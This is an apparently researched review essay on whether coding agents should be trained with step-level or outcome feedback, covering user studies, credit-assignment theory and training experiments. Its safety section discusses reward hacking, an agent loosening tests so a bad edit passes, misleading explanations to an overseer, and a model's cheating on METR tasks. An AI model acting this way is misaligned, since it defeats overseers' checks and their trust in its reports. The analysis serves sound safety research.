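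Hedwig is a coding agent that tries to learn how often to ask each developer for permission. Whenever it proposes an action, a small statistical model outside the language model scores it using 13 features, such as the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has refused similar actions. In the demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently. Actions between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead, but Hedwig lists them for later inspection. For actions below 0.20, it asks first. Each approval or refusal adjusts the model's weights, so an action that once needed permission may later go ahead without it.

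Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, and no real ones. They trained it on 20 made-up decisions from each and gave it two small programming jobs. They gave Claude Code the same jobs, with each developer's preferences as written instructions. Another language model then decided which of the 11 file changes each developer would have wanted to check.

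| Invented developer | Agent | Check-ins | Check-ins wanted | Wanted check-ins made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | 0 | – |
| Permissive | Claude Code | 0 | 0 | – |

Hedwig caught everything the cautious developer cared about, but interrupted the permissive one four times unnecessarily. The test had one run per condition and no users, so it shows that Hedwig's behaviour responds to past decisions but gives little evidence of whether anyone would enjoy working with it. If the paper's explanation of its plus and minus signs is right, the cautious developer's decisions in a separate illustration shifted the weight on risky kinds of change towards automatic approval. That looks wrong, though the mistake may be in the explanation.

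The design is still relevant to the mirroring argument, because approvals and refusals of single actions are about the closest thing to step labels in real use. Hedwig uses them to determine when it can stop asking for approval. If the design works, developers give feedback on single actions less often the longer they use the agent.

### Whether stepping in helps

Kumar and colleagues provide what looks like the best evidence for supervising agents step by step. Their participants used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to try to resolve 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they had contributed to. Some gave the agent the whole issue at once, while others divided it into sub-tasks and moved on only when they were satisfied with the last one. Developers who worked in increments succeeded on 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who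 handed over the whole issue.

The gap is large, but the developers chose their own approach. Those who worked in increments also read the existing code themselves more often (on 83% of issues, compared with 60%), so they may already have understood the problem better. The choice of issues, however, could have narrowed the gap. One participant, who already knew Cursor, handed over self-contained issues whole and guided the agent only through issues that touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, the issues handled in increments were harder, and the real advantage of that approach is larger than the measured gap. Success also meant that the developer was satisfied enough to submit the fix, and people may judge a fix less strictly after spending an hour shaping it. Kumar and colleagues calculated success from only 29 of the issues, ran no statistical tests and warn against generalising.

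Developers who worked in increments wrote a new prompt for each sub-task, so their turns were shorter and they averaged 11 prompts per issue, compared with 7 for the others. This didn't mean they checked every action. Participants as a whole stopped the agent early after only 11% of prompts, close to the 9% of turns that experienced Claude Code users interrupt. If the advantage is real, it comes from dividing the work into smaller turns.

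The developers' knowledge may have mattered more than their checking. They succeeded on 14 of 22 issues when they told the agent something it couldn't have learned from the issue or the test results, such as a project convention, and on 2 of 7 when they didn't. Testing or debugging by hand made no visible difference (10 of 19 issues with it, 6 of 10 without). A step score is a poor substitute for that kind of knowledge, because a −1 can mark an edit as wrong without explaining the project's convention.

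Stronger models can finish much longer tasks alone, so they may have closed the gap by now, but newer evidence doesn't settle this. In Cursor's figures on long conversations, too, users decided which tasks deserved more messages. Park and colleagues observed how people supervised 2026 agents in comparable sessions, but didn't measure which ways of supervising work best. A better test would randomly assign developers to hand over an issue whole or in parts.

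*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of two tools, rather than two ways of supervising the same tool. In April and May 2025, 20 students each spent 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, in random order. Copilot suggested code and answered questions, but the students had to run everything themselves. OpenHands, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could run the code and fix its own errors. All the students used Copilot regularly, and none had used an agent before.

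With the agent, the share of tasks done correctly rose from 25% to 60%. On the tasks they got right, students spent 12.5 minutes of their own time instead of 25.1, although the total was 27.9 minutes including the agent's working time. The students' own time counts only the gaps between the agent stopping and starting again, so it leaves out any time they spent watching it work. Even so, the students did less of the work and got better results. Much of what they did with Copilot was setting up software and copying error messages, which the agent could do itself.

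Chen and colleagues chose tasks that existing agents had failed to solve alone, so some of the 60% probably came from the students' messages. The result therefore doesn't show that human input had become useless. The convenience also had a drawback, as a majority of students (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). On the whole, students preferred to keep using Copilot, which may be partly habit.

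One of the three kinds of task went beyond ordinary software work: students had to collect data from the web and analyse it, and only those with the agent finished. These tasks still required some programming, so they are weak evidence about how people would supervise an agent that plans a trip or edits a report. Park and colleagues expect review to depend more on human judgement in fields like design, where tests can't show whether a result is good.

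### Why people stay involved

Distrust is the easiest of the three reasons to find. In the survey by Shukla and colleagues, 13 of the 21 engineers worried about subtle bugs that get through review, and 10 about security holes. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone, because it would make a technical decision in one part of a project, forget it and decide differently hours later. How much distrust matters depends on the stakes, and another developer was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Distrust makes the strongest case for checking single actions, because an unreliable agent can go wrong at any of them, but better models also weaken it more than the other two reasons.

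Even people who trust the agent completely may not know exactly what they want. A participant in Park and colleagues' study said that a plan can't capture all of his intent. The agent fills the gaps by guessing, and he sees the guesses only when he reviews the result. Some of these gaps are things the developer knew but didn't write down, which a better model could guess correctly or ask about. Others are things the developer hadn't thought about. In the shop example, the developer might notice only on seeing the repaired order list that it includes cancelled orders. A model could have found out beforehand what the developer wanted done with those only by raising the question itself.

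Developers usually need something to look at before they notice a gap in the requirements, and a search result or half-finished edit is rarely enough. Requirements that emerge during the work are therefore a much stronger reason to use shorter turns or produce an early rough version than to approve each action.

The largest study of responsibility, *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 448 Microsoft developers about what AI *should* do, as opposed to what it can do. The developers said where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they didn't want it to handle, and the researchers placed the answers on a five-level scale. The two most important boundaries on that scale are the action boundary, where AI goes from making suggestions to producing work that takes effect only after the developer signs off, and the decision-making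 boundary, where the sign-off becomes optional.

Most developers accepted AI that produces work under their oversight. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on it, and those who identified more with a task were less willing to let AI make the decisions. Developers were more willing to hand over decisions when a task was mentally demanding.

Accountability partly overlaps with distrust, though, because someone who will be blamed for an agent's mistakes has more to lose from them. If the agent never made mistakes, that worry would disappear, but the person would still need to explain the work. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he reads and approves every line because his coworkers make decisions in meetings that rely on him knowing exactly how the code works. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 engineers also worried about losing their understanding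 of their own code. On Reddit, Park and colleagues found a developer who occasionally rewrites a risky function without the agent to keep a mental map of the code.

This kind of responsibility leads people to read the finished code, which they can do once per turn or once per task. The sign-off in Choudhuri and colleagues' scale also applies to the result and doesn't require anyone to have watched the agent produce it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) likewise found that experienced developers plan before the agent starts, validate everything it produces, and generally enjoy using agents as long as they stay in control.

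People may be less careful in practice than their statements about responsibility suggest. Choudhuri and colleagues invited 8,000 developers and could use answers from 448, after discarding 412 people whose written answers had no real content. Developers with strong opinions about AI are therefore probably overrepresented. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues admitted several shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. One said he had reviewed every line of a feature he shipped and that the lines "looked legit", but the feature was written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier.

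The effect of identifying with a task doesn't fit any of the three reasons. Developers were least willing to give AI autonomy in work central to their professional identity, in design, and in work with other people. The survey's categories include mentoring and communicating with stakeholders, so this is also some evidence about work other than programming. But a senior developer who wants to mentor a new colleague herself has no use for an agent that asks her permission at every step, so there may be no agent steps to supervise.

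## What theory says about step-level feedback as unattended runs lengthen

As people leave agents unattended for longer, step-level supervision looks less like the way they use them. But a bad step also does more damage in a long unattended run, because nobody is there to catch it before it causes problems in later steps. Theory can help determine whether training should score steps that no user will look at, though it can't predict how people will use agents.

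### Why reliable steps matter more in long runs

Suppose a run succeeds only if every step does, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Steps in the run | Success at 98% per step | Success at 99% per step | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 9 |
| 60 | 30% | 55% | 25 |
| 300 | 0.2% | 5% | 5 |

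Raising per-step reliability from 98% to 99% adds about five times as many percentage points to the chance of completing a 60-step run as it does for a 5-step run. The gain peaks at around 70 steps and then shrinks, because a 300-step run will rarely succeed even at 99% reliability per step.

Real agents repair some of their mistakes, which changes these numbers a lot. Let c be the share of mistakes that the agent later repairs, so that each step causes a lasting failure with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). For a run of 60 steps:

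| Share of mistakes repaired | Success at 98% per step | Success at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 55% |
| 50% | 55% | 74% |
| 90% | 89% | 94% |

An agent that repairs most of its mistakes gains little from making fewer. If an agent gets 98% of steps right and repairs half its mistakes, learning to repair 90% of them adds 34 points, while halving its error rate adds 19. Step scores can also encourage repair. In the shop example, the grader gave +1 to action 5, which undid the bad edit.

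Adding up step scores can also give a high reward to reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi describes a 100-step process with 99% accuracy per step, which gets 99 steps right on average but has only a 37% chance of getting all of them right. Among 50 reasoning chains on a benchmark of school mathematics, 16% had an additive score of at least 0.80 and still reached a wrong answer. Multiplying the scores fixes this but makes learning slow at first. At 95% accuracy over 100 steps, the training signal for the product is only about 0.6% as strong as for the sum. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards the product as the model improves.

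Theory can estimate how much harder it gets to learn about a single step from the final result as runs grow longer. It does not show that training needs step scores, because outcome supervision also makes steps more reliable, and only training experiments can show which method does this better.

### How quickly the final result stops being informative

Credit assignment is easy when the mistake comes just before the end. If it comes sixty steps earlier, the later steps may have repaired it, or ruined the run for some other reason. Emadi's main theorem gives the minimum number of final results needed to tell whether step t was good or bad:

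n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

H is the number of steps in the run, so H − t steps follow step t. Δ² measures how much the state of the work tends to differ right after a good step t and right after a bad one. The coefficient η, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of that difference that can remain after one more step, and ε is the acceptable rate of wrong verdicts, counting both good steps judged bad and bad steps judged good. The bound applies when η^(H−t) × Δ² is at most 1.

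The theorem assumes that the model doesn't change while it produces the runs, and that the state of the work can be summarised so that the next state depends only on the current one. It also assumes that the two possibilities differ only at step t, that every step blurs the difference between them somewhat (η < 1), and that the final state determines whether the run passes or fails.

With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million final results can give information about a step at most about 110 steps earlier. With η = 0.7, the limit is 32 steps. Collecting more runs helps little, since doubling their number adds fewer than seven steps even at η = 0.9.

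In the compounding example without repair, η equals p. A later mistake hides the effect of an earlier one, because the run fails either way. The bound for a step sixty steps before the end is 3.4 times the bound for the last step at 98% reliability, and 556 times at 90%. A long run is therefore hard to learn from mainly when the agent is still unreliable or the run is much longer than sixty steps.

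Repair also makes mistakes harder to detect from the final result, but this is less of a problem because a kind of mistake that the agent nearly always fixes has little effect on that result. The exception is harm that the final check doesn't measure. An agent might fix the missing orders but copy customer data into a public log along the way, and no number of passing tests would reveal the leak.

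### A score every few steps

Trainers can also score more often than once at the end but less often than every step. Emadi defines *k-step supervision*, in which the learner gets a label at steps k, 2k, 3k and so on, plus the final result. With k = 1 this is almost full step-level supervision, and with k at least as large as H it is outcome supervision.

An inspection at step u reduces the distance the signal travels to reach an earlier step t from H − t steps to u − t. The hardest step to judge is then the one at the start of the longest gap between inspections. The best schedule spaces inspections evenly if every step blurs the signal equally, but parts of the work that blur it faster need more inspections.

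For a run of 60 actions with η = 0.9, the worst case looks like this:

| Interval between labels | Closest equivalent in use | Increase in the minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 action | Approving each action | 1.1 times |
| 10 actions | Replying after a typical Claude Code turn | 2.9 times |
| 60 actions | Reviewing the finished work | 556 times |

A label every ten actions achieves nearly all the savings. The value of η is only illustrative, because Emadi tested the theory on synthetic processes and school mathematics, not on agents. But the formula has no term for how often a user looks at the work. The best interval depends on how fast the signal fades, so any match with the length of a typical turn is a coincidence.

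These savings occur only if an inspection assesses the state of the work so far, as running the tests does. A grader who looks only at action 10 won't notice the bad edit in action 3.

One could also try to learn more from final results by rerunning a task many times from the same point, a form of Monte Carlo estimation. Emadi argues that these reruns tend to succeed or fail together, so even hundreds can provide only as much information as a few independent ones. In the school mathematics test, the limit was about two independent reruns. This restricts what a few starting points can reveal about steps in general. It matters less when estimating the value of one particular state, because separately sampled reruns from that state are independent evidence about it.

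A bigger gap in the argument is that Emadi's bound covers tests that use only the final results, but someone training an agent can also see the intermediate states. The trainer could first learn which final states pass, then which earlier states tend to lead to those, and so on back to the start. Each comparison spans a single step, so no signal has to last through sixty steps. This works if different runs keep passing through the same states.

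### When final results are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use that condition to reach a much more favourable conclusion about outcome supervision. They start with a fixed collection of runs, each with only a total score, and fit step scores whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. Any method designed for step scores can then train on the fitted ones. Their theorem limits how wrong these scores can be about a policy π, meaning a way of choosing actions:

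|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / N)

J(π) is the average total score π actually gets, and J_r̂(π) is the average according to the fitted scores. N is the number of recorded runs, |R| is the number of candidate scoring rules (which must include the true one), and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The symbol ≲ leaves out a constant. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across states and actions, of how often π takes an action in a given state to how often the policy that produced the data did.

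It is surprising that this works, because the fitted scores could give too much credit to action 3 and too little to action 5 and still add up correctly. But other runs reach or leave the state between those actions by a different route. In those runs the two errors don't cancel, so the fit gets worse and the method can correct them.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the length of the run, but those factors can be large. To keep the bound the same, the number of examples has to grow with the cube of the number of steps, so runs of 60 steps may need up to 1,728 times as many examples as runs of 5. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower.

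Coverage is a more serious problem for agents. The state of an agent like Codex includes its whole history, so the same state almost never recurs. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models treated token by token, where coverage of states becomes coverage of entire trajectories. If a new version of an agent is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action in a trajectory, it is 1.6 times as likely to produce the whole sequence after 5 actions (1.1⁵), but 304 times as likely after 60 (1.1⁶⁰). Emadi says deep reasoning falls outside their theorem for this reason.

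The theorem might still apply if the state were described more coarsely. Two agents that reach the same version of the shop's code through different histories are in nearly the same position. But it is hard to know in general whether the code alone captures enough, since one agent may have read the invoice module and the other not. Neither theorem therefore settles the matter for long agent runs.

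The result also applies only to data already collected. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that gather new data as they learn. It shows that final results are enough under a similar coverage condition, with a number of runs that again grows with H³. But it also gives a problem in which learning from final results takes exponentially more data than learning from step scores. Runs in that problem have only two steps, and the data requirement grows with the complexity of the reward, so outcome supervision can fail badly for reasons unrelated to the length of a run.

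Even where step scores help, people may not have to supply them. Jia and colleagues prove that a step's *advantage*, the amount by which an action raises or lowers the expected final score, can serve as its reward without changing which policy is best. With the rerun counts from the shop example, the advantage of action 3 is 6/16 − 12/16, or about −0.38. Using the chance of success as the reward can lead to a worse policy, because an agent could collect about 0.75 points each time it read a harmless file while its chances were good, whereas it would get nothing for those readings if the reward were the advantage.

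### Learning from mistakes that nobody corrected

Making training resemble supervised use can also backfire if the agent then works alone. A result from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert, shows how this can happen.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters. Over T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. This is because its first mistake can put it in a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no examples to follow and so makes more mistakes.

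If the learner instead has error rate ε in the situations it gets *itself* into, the extra cost is at most uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. With ε at 1%, the limits are:

| Where the 1% error rate holds | 5 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the expert's situations | 0.25 | 36 |
| In the learner's own situations, u = 1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
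| In the learner's own situations, u = 5 | 0.25 | 3 |

These are worst cases, and a 1% error rate may be harder to reach in the learner's own situations, which are messier. The advantage also disappears if a single mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can ruin the rest of the run, because u is then as large as T. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u stays small.

Ross and colleagues use a method called DAgger to train on the right situations. The learner acts, the expert records what they would have done in each situation, and the learner trains on all the answers collected so far before trying again. The expert doesn't have to take control, so the learner's mistakes play out and become part of the training data.

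Records of closely supervised use lack these situations. If the developer in the shop example rejects action 3, the record doesn't include a case where the agent has broken the invoices and has to notice. A model that copies such successful sessions may do well as long as someone keeps rejecting its bad edits. When it runs overnight, it has to deal with broken invoices for the first time. The rewritten steps in *ToolComp* leave a similar gap. Under DAgger, the annotators would have written down the better step but let the model continue from its own step.

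The theorem concerns copying an expert, so it isn't an objection to step-level supervision in general. Reinforcement learning on a model's own unattended attempts already exposes the model to its own mistakes, whether the score comes at every step or only at the end. Step labels on those attempts can also mark where the agent should have noticed that something was wrong. The problem is copying the corrections people make during use. The premise that training should resemble use still holds, but for an agent that will work alone, that means use in which nobody steps in.

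### A safety case that doesn't depend on users

Some researchers want to supervise steps for safety, regardless of how people use AI. Stuhlmüller and Byun made this case in 2022 for Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. They describe a spectrum of AI systems. At one end, people understand how the system divides up a task and supervise its reasoning directly. At the other, training optimises the whole system for the final result.

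One argument for step-level supervision is that many important tasks have no result to train on. A thirty-year forecast, for example, can't be graded in time to train the system that made it. But a supervisor can judge a literature review on iron supplements without knowing whether the supplements work, by checking whether the system asked a clear question, looked for randomised trials and excluded biased studies. Longer agent tasks come closer to having no usable result, since their results arrive later and take more work to check.

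The other reason is that a capable system may learn to make results look good instead of improving them. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry about extreme cases, in which AI systems compromise sensors or corrupt institutions to get a high score. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is a much smaller version of the problem. Training that never rewards the final measurement gives the system less reason to tamper with it.

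Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal requires much more than step scores. People have to be able to break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, and the system should do as little opaque computation as possible between them. An agent that gets a score for each of 300 tool calls, with its reasoning hidden, doesn't meet that standard. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that training a whole system on one metric can almost always improve that metric, and that this approach won in computer vision and language processing. They suggest that a process-based system could resist the pressure to train this way by rejecting changes that make its parts harder to understand. A commenter on the post objected that the system's maintainers would be under the same pressure and might never build in such a safeguard.

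A more precise proposal is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested on programming, loan applications and simple grid worlds. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes an innocent-looking step now because it will help the agent cheat the reward later.

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, treats MONA as the same idea as an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky and explains the mechanism. The agent works in isolation and proposes a step. An overseer judges whether the step looks like a good idea, taking its likely consequences into account, and training uses only that judgement. What actually happens after the step never affects its reward. Write m_t for the overseer's approval of step t. The credit for that step is then:

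Ordinary reinforcement learning: r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

MONA: m_t

The difference matters even when every step has a score. Suppose the agent in the shop example loosens the invoice tests early on so that its bad edit will pass later. With ordinary step rewards, training can still reinforce the loosening despite a low score for that step, because the step also gets credit for the passing tests that follow. Under MONA, the step's only reward is the score the overseer gave it at the time. Step-level supervision therefore doesn't protect against this kind of cheating unless training also stops later rewards from counting toward earlier steps.

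Byrnes agrees that the method solves this narrow problem, because training no longer rewards the agent for gaining power in the real world. He thinks two other problems remain. The agent still learns to please the overseer, which could eventually include giving misleading explanations when the overseer can't check them. It may also still develop goals about the distant future, since thinking about consequences helps it predict what a thoughtful overseer will approve.

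Byrnes also expects the method to make advanced AI much less useful, although he thought it might not reduce the usefulness of the systems of the time and might even increase it. In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it tempers steel at. This may be an excellent question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't tell it from a thousand similar questions that wouldn't help. The AI has no reason to prefer the useful question unless the overseer can recognise it. Byrnes warns that his objections may have good answers he hasn't found.

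Neither safety case needs a user who works step by step. The judge can be a grader who sees the steps only during training, and in Byrnes's account the overseer checks only a random sample. A step can also be large. Byrnes lets the AI think unwatched for five hours, as long as it has no internet access or human contact. A background agent with its own copy of the shop's code could complete the whole fix as one step, provided it can't affect anything outside the copy and someone judges the change before the merge. But larger steps give the agent more opportunity to cheat within a step, such as by loosening the invoice tests before it submits the result.

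Step-level feedback still requires a grader who can judge the step, and longer runs make that harder. In the shop example, a grader can recognise the bad edit after reading the invoice code for a minute. The same grader may have to work through 299 earlier actions before judging the 300th action of an overnight run.

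## What training experiments show

Several teams have trained the same agent with and without step scores, and the step scores usually helped. But nobody interrupted, corrected or answered the agents during testing, so better preparation for such interaction can't explain the improvement. Most of these experiments are therefore good evidence about credit assignment but poor evidence about the mirroring argument.

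### Comparing actions taken from the same state

In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) score steps without asking anyone to judge them. They trained two small versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. ALFWorld is a simulated household where the agent has up to 50 steps to follow text instructions, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.1 million products, where the agent has to find and buy one that fits a description.

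Their main baseline is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that scores only whole attempts. Like REINFORCE, it gives every action in an attempt the same weight. The baseline is the average over a group of attempts at the same task, eight in this case, and R_i is the final score of attempt i:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The new method, GiGPO, adds a second comparison:

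1. The agent makes its eight attempts from the same starting point.
2. The program looks for states that occurred more than once, such as the same page of search results, whether in different attempts or twice in one attempt.
3. For each visit to that state, it notes the action the agent took and adds up the rewards that followed, counting later rewards a little less.
4. It subtracts the average of these sums for that state, so each action gets a score relative to the other actions from the same place.
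5. It adds this step score to the score for the whole attempt.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a search page in WebShop. In one attempt, the agent clicks the second item, which is wrong, then goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another, it goes to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose a purchase earns 1 point, each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95, and the agent buys the item one step after the correct click.

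| Action on the search page | Discounted reward | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| First item (correct) | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Second item (wrong, but the agent goes back) | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page (the attempt fails) | 0 | −0.60 |

The order makes sense, but the wrong click gets a positive score. A human grader, who judges a step's correctness rather than its value, would probably have given it −1.

GiGPO worked well in these tests. The table shows average success rates over three training runs for the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The version that does divide came within 2.4 points of these figures.

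| Model | Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | WebShop | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% |

The extra comparison adds about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. But it doesn't replace outcome supervision. When Feng and colleagues removed the score for the whole attempt and kept only the step scores, success fell substantially on every kind of task.

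A separate team got a similar result. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a rerun of the smaller model on ALFWorld, in which GRPO scored 75.8% and GiGPO scored 85.5%. The 9.7-point gain is smaller than the original 13.3 points but still large.

It is less clear whether GiGPO would help a coding agent, because it needs repeated states. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the groups of matching states had at least two members, partly because an untrained agent often returns to earlier states. An agent that edits files seldom returns to exactly the same state, and if no states repeat, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends state matching to AppWorld, a benchmark built around complex software, by treating identical output from a program call as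 the same state. That gives more matches, but two attempts can produce the same error message after very different work.

The tasks are also short. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (October 2026) still used the same two benchmarks, with limits of 50 and 15 steps, and most of its agents saw only their two latest steps. A typical Claude Code turn has about ten actions, so these experiments are closer in length to an ordinary turn than to an overnight run.

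Resemblance to human use can't explain GiGPO's gain, because no person judges a step or sends a message during training or testing. The step scores come entirely from rewards the environment returns.

### Learning step rewards from finished attempts

State matching is hopeless in open-ended conversation, where the same situation almost never comes up twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second model to supply the step scores instead. Their method, iStar, takes pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, and trains the second model to prefer the better one. The reward for an action is then:

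r(a) = β × log(π_φ(a) / π_old(a))

Here π_φ(a) is the probability that the second model gives to the action, π_old(a) is the probability that the agent's previous version gave it, and β sets the scale. An action gets +0.69β if the second model gives it twice the probability that the previous version did, and −0.69β if it gives it half. As with GiGPO, the agent also gets a score for the whole attempt. Nobody labels individual steps, so the second model is trained only on which finished attempts went better.

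The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Adding iStar to RLOO, an outcome-only algorithm similar to GRPO, raised success on WebShop from 77.4% to 86.5%. On VisualSokoban, a puzzle game in which one careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, success rose from 86.3% to 91.7%.

GiGPO also looks less impressive in these experiments. Liu and colleagues' GRPO baseline reached 80.1% on WebShop, higher than the 75.2% that Feng and colleagues originally reported for GiGPO with the same base model. GiGPO still did better than GRPO, at 84.1%, but its lead shrank from 9.1 points to 4. On VisualSokoban the two were practically level (85.9% and 85.6%). Liu and colleagues report the best validation score from each run, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the size of the gain from step scores clearly depends on how well the outcome baseline does.

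The benefit of step-level supervision also depends on which step scores the trainers use. Adding VisualSokoban's built-in step reward to RLOO raised success only from 85.9% to 87.5% in a single run. With the learned step rewards, success reached 93.0%. Scoring every token instead of every step gave 89.1%, so finer scores weren't better, even though they follow the model's work more closely.

The third benchmark, SOTOPIA, comes closest to testing the mirroring argument. The agent plays a character with a private goal and talks with another language model playing another character. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well the agent achieved its goal. In hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 6.68 after training with GRPO and 7.16 with iStar. When the model talked to itself, it scored 7.92 with GRPO and 8.06 with iStar. The paper reports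 these gains as 48% and 14%, but they are 0.48 and 0.14 points, or about 7% and 2%.

Resemblance to real use could play some part here, because the partner's replies change the situation partway through, as a user's messages would. But the partner doesn't supervise the agent by approving its actions or correcting its work, and it may have a different goal for the conversation. GPT-4o was also both the partner and the judge. The better scores could easily come from credit assignment too, since a single rating at the end of a long conversation has the same problem as a single test at the end of a long task.

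### Training only on the steps that change the outcome

Many steps hardly matter. Whether the agent in the shop example reads the file before or after running the tests makes little difference, but which function it edits could decide the outcome. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, therefore train only on steps where a different action would have turned failure into success. Their method, CSO, works like this:

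1. The agent attempts a large set of tasks, and the program keeps the failed attempts.
2. At each step of a failed attempt, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five other actions.
3. The same model then scores the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step stays in the running if the agent's action scores low (the threshold is 0.45) and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
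4. The program puts the better action in place of the original, and the agent continues from there by itself.
5. If the agent now gets the right answer, the two actions form a training pair, and the agent learns to prefer the one that led to success.

CSO would ignore the bad edit in the shop example, because that attempt succeeded. The method takes much less computation than rerunning the task from every step, but building its training data took 19% more tokens than scoring every step with Claude without any reruns.

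The agent was CK-Pro-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on successful examples. Li and colleagues tested it on 103 text questions from GAIA, which require several steps of searching and reasoning, and on 100 search tasks from XBench-DeepSearch.

| Further training | What the feedback covers | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.9% | 23% |
| ETO | Whole attempts | 38.9% | 22% |
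| Step-DPO | Every step, scored by Claude | 38.9% | 25% |
| IPR | Steps from successful and failed attempts | 44.6% | 24% |
| CSO | Steps that changed the outcome | 49.5% | 29% |

Step-DPO is the simplest form of step-level supervision in the table, and on GAIA it did no better than feedback on whole attempts. It helped with the easiest questions but not the harder ones, a difference Li and colleagues attribute to Claude's scores becoming less accurate. CSO beat IPR by about five questions on each benchmark, so that ranking is less certain than the gain over no further training.

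Most of the advantage comes from checking the final result. When Li and colleagues skipped the reruns and trusted Claude's scores, they got 4,126 training pairs instead of 671, but GAIA accuracy fell to 43.6%. When they kept the reruns and skipped Claude's scores, accuracy was 48.5%. Some of the gain also comes from copying a stronger model. When they used the agent's own successful actions instead of Claude's, accuracy was 42.7%, and the improvement over the starting model was half that of the full method. They write that CSO needs supervision at only 16% of steps, but 671 is 16% of the 4,126 candidate pairs, so the share of all steps is presumably smaller.

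Of these methods, CSO looks most like a person using an agent, because someone more competent replaces a bad action and the agent carries on. A defender of the mirroring argument could compare this to the developer rejecting the edit to the date function. But only the scoring of proposed actions resembles the developer's judgement, and scoring alone did worse than the outcome check. The agent also gets no sign during the attempt that anyone has intervened, and nobody intervenes on GAIA or XBench. The benchmark results show that the agent makes fewer serious mistakes when working alone, which is useful for unattended runs, but they don't show that it would respond well to correction.

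### Human labels without a trained agent

None of these step scores came from people. The human labels in *AgentProcessBench* would be more relevant, since they are close to what a user might think of each action, but Fan and colleagues used them to train a judge, not an agent. After training on 800 of the labelled trajectories, the judge's agreement with the human labels on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

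They also tested whether step scores help choose the best of eight finished attempts at a GAIA task. A judge first picks the attempts it predicts will succeed, then uses its own step labels to choose among them. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, this raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.2%. All the percentages in the comparison fit a set of 53 tasks, so the gain is probably four tasks. With each of two other strong judges, the gain was only one task. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%.

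Choosing among finished attempts is like comparing several pull requests and merging one. It doesn't resemble step-by-step use, because all eight attempts are over before the judge sees any of them. It also can't show how an agent would adapt if it were trained on the labels.

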